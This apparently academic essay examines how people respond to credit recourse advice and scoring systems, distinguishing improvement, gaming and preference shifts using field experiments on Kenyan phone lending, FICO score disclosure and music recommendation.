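A recommender system influences its users many times a day and learns from the results, whereas a bank may advise an applicant once and never find out what she came to want. The bank therefore has no built-in reason to shift her preferences. It could acquire such a reason if it trained its advice program on how many people finish their plans or come back to borrow more, because the program would then do better by making people want loans. Choosing advice for that purpose without telling the applicant would be manipulation in Ashton and Franklin's sense.

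Advice could also unintentionally lead people to value what the model rewards. Suppose the bank recommends that the loan applicant raise her surplus by €133, although this takes her 4 units of effort and the cards would take 2. She moves to a cheaper flat, gets used to spending less and begins to enjoy saving. Another €100 of surplus now takes her only 1.4 units. At that rate, the original €133 would have taken 1.87 units and been the easiest route, so the advice became correct because she followed it.

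Her earlier and later selves disagree about whether it was good advice. If the loan is worth 5 units to her, these are their gains from each route:

| Route | Gain by her earlier costs | Gain by her later costs |
|---|---|---|
| Raise surplus by €133 | 1 | 3.13 |
| Gain two record points with cards | 3 | 3 |

The initial-self rule favours the cards and the final-self rule favours the surplus. ParetoUD allows both, since both selves prefer either route to having no loan, but it doesn't rank them. The rule may therefore not cause the paralysis in recourse that it causes in other cases, because someone who wants a loan usually gains something from any manageable way of getting it. The table leaves out the harm of defaulting, and that harm is a better reason to prefer the surplus than any guess about what she will come to enjoy.

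The same process could go badly. She might come to care about her credit score for its own sake and keep opening cards after she has the loan. Or she might take on extra hours to buy a home for her family and end up seldom seeing them. Kanwal and Tran give a similar example of a parent whose work to support the family undermines the commitment that motivated it. A program that measures only effort and acceptance would rate her plan a success.

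People may also draw conclusions about themselves from advice. The 65-year-old whose bank mentions her debt and income but not her age could wrongly conclude that she is bad with money, just as the woman in Brown's example could form a false picture of herself.

The opposite danger is that people stop wanting what they were refused. An applicant who believes she will never get a mortgage may decide that she prefers to rent. She may have compared the two and found that renting suits her, or, like Elster's fox, she may have stopped wanting the loan because she thinks she can't get it. One way to tell is to ask whether she would want the loan again if she had a realistic way of getting it. This adds to the argument that recourse helps people plan, because advice that arrives soon after a refusal could also keep a person from giving up a goal only because it looks out of reach. If a bank gives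 advice only on request, it will miss those who have already given up. Very demanding advice could instead convince an applicant that the goal is hopeless.

Adaptive preferences also raise a problem for personalised advice. Suppose one applicant finds extra hours hard because she looks after her parents and has long assumed that nobody else will, while her brother finds them easy because she does the caring. A program like PEAR would learn that a unit of surplus takes her 3 units of effort and him 1.2. If it knew the knock-on effect on their credit records, it would recommend the cards to her and extra shifts to him. Both would get loans, but only he could repay. The program would have fitted its advice to her effort as intended, but its single number for effort does not distinguish between what she dislikes and what an unfair arrangement makes difficult. Paid care for her parents might reduce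 that effort without changing what she wants.

A lender cannot resolve these questions for her, but it can avoid deciding them without telling her. It could show her several routes, say which would make her more likely to repay, and explain what each would require of her over the following months. It could let her switch routes halfway and still count what she has done, and ask whether she still wants the loan before giving her more advice. Consent is easier to arrange here than in a video feed, because the advice is a single proposal with a stated purpose and she has time to refuse it. However, she cannot yet get a reliable warning of how the plan might change her, since lenders would first have to follow people who took similar advice and ask them what they came to want.

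## How do real people respond, and can the kinds of response be told apart?

Most research on recourse and gaming uses simulated people, who respond as programmed. Three large experiments instead tested phone users in Kenya, student loan borrowers in the United States and music listeners online. They show what people do when they learn that a system is scoring or tracking them, though none gave advice to refused applicants.

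### Phone users paid to look rich

Some lenders in Kenya make small loans through phone apps that score applicants on how they use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a news report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule and then took $30,000 in a day.

An earlier version of their paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), describes how they imitated such a system with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app recorded when people called, texted or charged their phones, but not the content of calls or messages. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them. For example, a participant could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) in a week if the app guessed that she had a high income. The researchers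 could check the guess against her answers to a survey from the day she joined.

They first measured how hard each behaviour is to change by paying randomly chosen people for one behaviour at a time. Each extra US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while each extra cent per weekend call to someone outside their contacts led to about one more such call. The researchers then assumed that

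change in behaviour = payment per action / difficulty of changing it

The estimated difficulty was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.591 for making a call. People with higher incomes tended to make more calls and send fewer texts, so a standard rule for predicting income added 0.625 cents to the payment for each call and deducted 0.395 cents for each text. The formula predicts that a typical participant who knew the rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only one more call. The researchers' "robust" rule, which allowed for this response, deducted only 0.107 cents for each text and kept the payment for each call nearly as high, at 0.542 cents.

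In the last part of the experiment, some participants were told only to use their phones like a high earner. Others also saw the rule and a calculator for trying different numbers of calls and texts. The table shows how their weekly behaviour differed from their behaviour in weeks without incentives, with standard errors in brackets.

| Behaviour | Payment per action under the standard rule | Change when the rule was hidden | Change when people saw the rule |
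|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.625 cents | −6.6 (9.9) | +11.8 (9.1) |
| Texts sent | −0.395 cents | +14.4 (16.4) | −15.7 (15.0) |
| Texts received | +0.065 cents | +12.0 (20.6) | −11.9 (18.8) |

People who had to guess the rule seem to have guessed wrong about calls and sent texts, but none of these changes is statistically significant. The effect on predictions is clearer. Björkegren and colleagues report that, across all the characteristics they tested, revealing the standard rule made its predictions 23% worse, while revealing the robust rule made its 9.3% worse.

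This was gaming, since a week of extra phone calls does not raise anyone's income. But the researchers had invited it and had discussed with participants how to change each behaviour. Their model also excluded behaviour that affects the target, so the experiment does not show how often people choose to improve when they could either improve or game. The rules for predicting income also had little accuracy to lose, because a dozen phone behaviours together explained only about 2% of the variation in income.

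### Borrowers who see their credit scores

Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, studied 406,994 student loan borrowers over two years. In June 2015 their lender, Sallie Mae, began showing customers their FICO score, a credit score that many US lenders use. The web page with the score also gave two main reasons for it, such as a short credit history or a late payment. Sallie Mae emailed most borrowers every quarter when a new score was available. A randomly chosen tenth did not receive these emails.

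In the first year, 32% of the people who received emails looked at their scores, 8 percentage points more than in the group without emails. After a year, those who received emails were 0.7 percentage points less likely to have a payment at least 30 days overdue, a relative fall of 4%. Their scores averaged 0.7 points higher, on a scale from 300 to 850.

These averages include the many people who never looked at their scores. If the emails worked only by getting people to look, those who looked because of an email became 9 percentage points less likely to pay late, and their scores rose by 8.2 points. But an email from a lender may also remind someone that a payment is due. If so, these figures overstate the effect of seeing the score.

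The fall in late payments is better evidence of improvement than a higher score would be, because paying on time is close to what lenders want to predict. A higher score alone would not show improvement, since the score also depends on things like the mix of credit a person uses.

It is less clear whether the borrowers learned what to do. In a survey that a small share of them completed, those who had received emails were less likely to overestimate their scores, but no better at identifying actions that would improve their creditworthiness. They may only have learned that their scores were lower than they thought. The experiment therefore supports showing people their scores more than giving them recourse advice. These borrowers also already had loans, and nobody had promised them a better decision if their scores rose.

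Tests of recourse advice itself have been much smaller. In one, by Esfahani and colleagues, 12 people played fictional applicants and did not have to carry out the plans they chose.

### Listeners who expect recommendations

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* reports an experiment on people who steer a recommender system. The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person used a music player for two five-minute sessions. Half expected to receive personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information. The player actually chose every song at random.

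People who thought the algorithm was tracking likes and dislikes pressed the like or dislike button for 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought it was tracking listening time. People who expected recommendations pressed the buttons for 3.6 more songs than those who did not, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They also spent less time on each song, which is consistent with giving up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm their tastes.

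The researchers assigned people to groups at random and drew everyone's songs from the same pool, so the groups should have had the same tastes on average. The differences in their behaviour therefore came from what they believed about the system. A platform that didn't know this might compare the two groups' likes and wrongly conclude that one group enjoyed the songs less, or had stronger opinions about them.

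Information about what the algorithm tracked had about the same effect on everyone, which fits less well with the idea that people were planning ahead. If they were, it should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers reply that people also changed behaviour that nobody had mentioned. For example, those who heard only about listening time pressed the like and dislike buttons less. The promise of recommendations also had a larger effect on frequent users of music services, who had more to gain from good recommendations. It led them to press the buttons for 4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 more for other people.

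Nearly half of the participants said afterwards that they try to steer the platforms they normally use. Some keep several accounts for different moods, or use private browsing to keep the platform from learning from what they do.

### One change with several explanations

Outside an experiment, it is harder to tell why someone has changed her behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which hoping to qualify for a larger loan was one of the five main reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts. Someone who does this could have the same balance in any of three cases. She may be building a reserve that will help her repay, which is improvement. She may have borrowed the money from a cousin and plan to return it once the lender has seen her balance, which is gaming. Or she may have started saving for the loan and come to like having savings, which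 is a preference shift.

| | Improvement | Gaming | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Her features and the target | Her features, but not the target | What she wants or finds costly; her features and the target may follow |
| Loan example | She works longer hours and her surplus reaches €533 | She opens unused cards and gains two record points | She begins to enjoy spending less, and her surplus rises |
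| What later data would show | She is more likely to repay than before | She is no more likely to repay than before | She makes different choices even when they do not affect the loan |
| Who is entitled to object | The applicant, if the bank still refuses her | The bank, if it loses money; other applicants, if she takes their place | The applicant, if a system caused the shift without her agreement |

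The bank has little ground to complain about gaming if it recommended the cards itself, or if a creditworthy applicant used them to get around the bank's mistake. It has no right to object to a preference shift merely because the applicant no longer wants to borrow.

A preference shift can also lead to improvement or gaming, depending on whether she comes to value saving or the credit score itself.

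### Which responses change the relation between features and target?

Gaming and improvement can affect a lender's data differently. *Causal Strategic Classification*, by Horowitz and Rosenfeld, distinguishes changes in how common each profile is, P(X), from changes in how often people with a given profile meet the target, P(Y | X). Gaming and improvement both change P(X), because people move to new profiles, but they differ in their effect on P(Y | X).

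Suppose a bank looks only at credit records. It has 100 applicants with six points, of whom 90 would repay, and 100 with four points, of whom 30 would repay. Everyone in the second group then opens cards until they have six points. The cards do not affect anyone's ability to repay, so the repayment rate at six points becomes an average of the two old rates:

0.5 · 90% + 0.5 · 30% = 60%

Gaming has therefore changed the relation between the credit record and repayment. A bank that still expects 90% of people with six points to repay will lose money.

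Now suppose the bank looks only at monthly surplus. In the loan example, everyone with a surplus of at least €500 repays. If 100 people raise their surplus from €400 to €500, they will repay too, so the repayment rate at €500 is still 100%. Horowitz and Rosenfeld prove that the relationship between the model's inputs and the target stays the same in general if the model uses only causes of the target and these are independent of any unrecorded causes.

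The second condition can easily fail. Suppose that repayment also depended on job security, which the bank does not record, and that people with a high surplus tended to have secure jobs. Someone who reached the same surplus through overtime would be more likely to repay than before, but less likely than others with that surplus. The repayment rate at that surplus would fall even though her own chance of repaying had risen.

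The relation between profile and target can also change when people act on a cause, if effect variables influence who gets which advice. Knowing what someone did may then help predict whether she meets the target, even when her new profile is already known. König and colleagues identify this as one way advice can stop working after retraining.

Gaming can leave the relation unchanged if the data already include every cause of the target. In the loan example, surplus alone determines repayment, so nobody at (4, 6) would repay, whether they opened cards to get there or had always been there. A change in the relation is therefore a reason to suspect gaming but does not prove it, and gaming can also occur without such a change.

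A lender that misjudges how people respond can make many more mistakes. In a test on credit card fraud data with simulated responses, Horowitz and Rosenfeld's method, which allows for responses that change the outcome being predicted, was right about 87% of the time. A method that treated every response as gaming was right 78% of the time, and an ordinarily trained model, which ignored responses, was right 67% of the time.

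### Three tests

The most direct test is to see whether people meet the target after the system accepts them. If each person who moved to a new profile became either as likely to repay as those who were already there, or no more likely than before, then

share who improved = (repayment rate of people who moved − old profile's rate) / (new profile's rate − old profile's rate)

With the bank's original repayment rates of 30% for people with four points and 90% for people with six, a 60% rate among people who moved from four to six would mean that half of them had improved. But the bank normally refuses everyone with four points, so it would have to lend to some of them to learn the 30% figure.

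People who game may also differ from those who don't. Björkegren and colleagues point out that if the ability to game is correlated with the target, gaming can make predictions more accurate. For example, well-organised people may be better both at finding the right cards and at repaying loans. The bank would then overestimate how many people had improved. To avoid this, it could choose at random whom to advise, then lend to a random sample of both the people it advised and those it didn't, whatever their new scores. This would be expensive, and some borrowers would default.

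Another test is to remove the incentive and see whether people return to their old behaviour. In the Kenyan experiment, the researchers used weeks with a flat payment to estimate how people normally used their phones. During the stage that measured how hard each behaviour was to change, the flat payment usually went to about a third of participants each week, according to their 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. A lender has fewer chances to do this, though it could watch what borrowers do after they get their loans.

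How long a change in behaviour lasts does not prove whether it was gaming or improvement. Someone who worked extra hours to get a loan may cut them afterwards, even though the extra income was real. Someone else may keep unused credit cards open because closing them is a nuisance.

In the student loan experiment, Sallie Mae similarly stopped emailing 37,393 borrowers after three quarters. A year later, Homonoff and colleagues found no significant difference between these borrowers' finances and those of borrowers who still received emails. This suggests that continued reminders were unnecessary, but it does not show what would happen without an incentive, because lenders were still using the scores.

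A third test is to vary what people know about the rule, as the Kenyan and music experiments did. If people who know the rule behave differently from otherwise similar people who don't, the difference is a response to the rule. But that response could be improvement, if the rule rewards causes of the target. People who are told nothing also have their own theories about the rule. In the music experiment, listeners who were given no information pressed the like and dislike buttons more than those who were told about listening time, probably because they assumed that these buttons matter on most platforms. A lender that reveals its rule to some applicants also can't stop them from telling others.

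No single test is enough, as these four possible stories about the loan applicant show:

| What happens | Is she more likely to repay? | What does she do once the loan no longer depends on it? | Would she have done it without knowing the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She opens unused cards to get the loan | No | She stops opening cards | No |
| She works extra hours to get the loan | Yes, while the extra income lasts | She cuts her hours | No |
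| She saves to get the loan and comes to enjoy it | Yes | She keeps saving | No |
| She had already decided to spend less | Yes | She keeps saving | Yes |

Repayment data distinguish the cards from the extra hours. Removing the incentive distinguishes the extra hours from a new enjoyment of saving. Varying what people know shows whether the advice led to the saving. Even together, these tests can mislead, because an applicant who moved to a cheaper flat may keep saving after the incentive is removed only because she has signed a two-year lease.

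### What would have to be measured

To recognise a preference shift, one needs evidence about something that nobody observes directly. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, propose describing each user with a pair of equations:

next internal state = f(present internal state, what the system shows her, other influences)

observed behaviour = g(present internal state, what the system shows her, other influences)

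A person's internal state includes things like her preferences. A similar pair of equations describes the system, which takes her behaviour as its input. The model must let the system affect her internal state, because otherwise it can't represent a preference shift.

In a simple example from the paper, a viewer's attention span depends on the videos she has seen:

next attention span = 0.5 · (present attention span) + video quality

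watch time = video quality · (present attention span)

Suppose two viewers each watch a video for 2 minutes. The first has an attention span of 2 and saw a video of quality 1, while the second has an attention span of 1 and saw a video of quality 2. An auditor who sees only watch times cannot tell them apart. But the first viewer's next attention span will be 2 and the second's will be 2.5, so if both then see a video of quality 1, they will watch for 2 and 2.5 minutes. An auditor can therefore learn about people's internal state by showing them the same item, provided that the equations are right.

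For the loan applicant, the internal state would include her finances, her preferences and her beliefs about the bank's rule. Her recorded features are the observed behaviour. Improvement changes her finances, a preference shift changes what she wants, and gaming changes the record without changing her ability to repay. A bank that keeps only her latest record cannot tell these three responses apart. To do so, it also needs her profile from before she acted, what it told her and when, what she did, and whether she repaid.

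The bank must be able to link these data for each person. Dean and colleagues contrast their approach with performative prediction, which describes how a whole population changes. If the average credit record rises by one point, population figures alone do not show whether everyone gained one point or half the applicants gained two, or how they did it.

Preferences need to be measured separately, because they cannot be inferred from the record or from repayment. Someone could ask the applicant before she receives advice, and again a year later, whether she would rather work extra hours or live on less if the loan did not depend on her answer. Applicants who received no advice should answer the same questions, since preferences also change for unrelated reasons. Ideally, an independent researcher would ask the questions and keep the individual answers from the bank. Applicants might change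 their answers if they thought the bank would use them, just as the listeners changed how they used the like and dislike buttons when they expected the system to learn from them.
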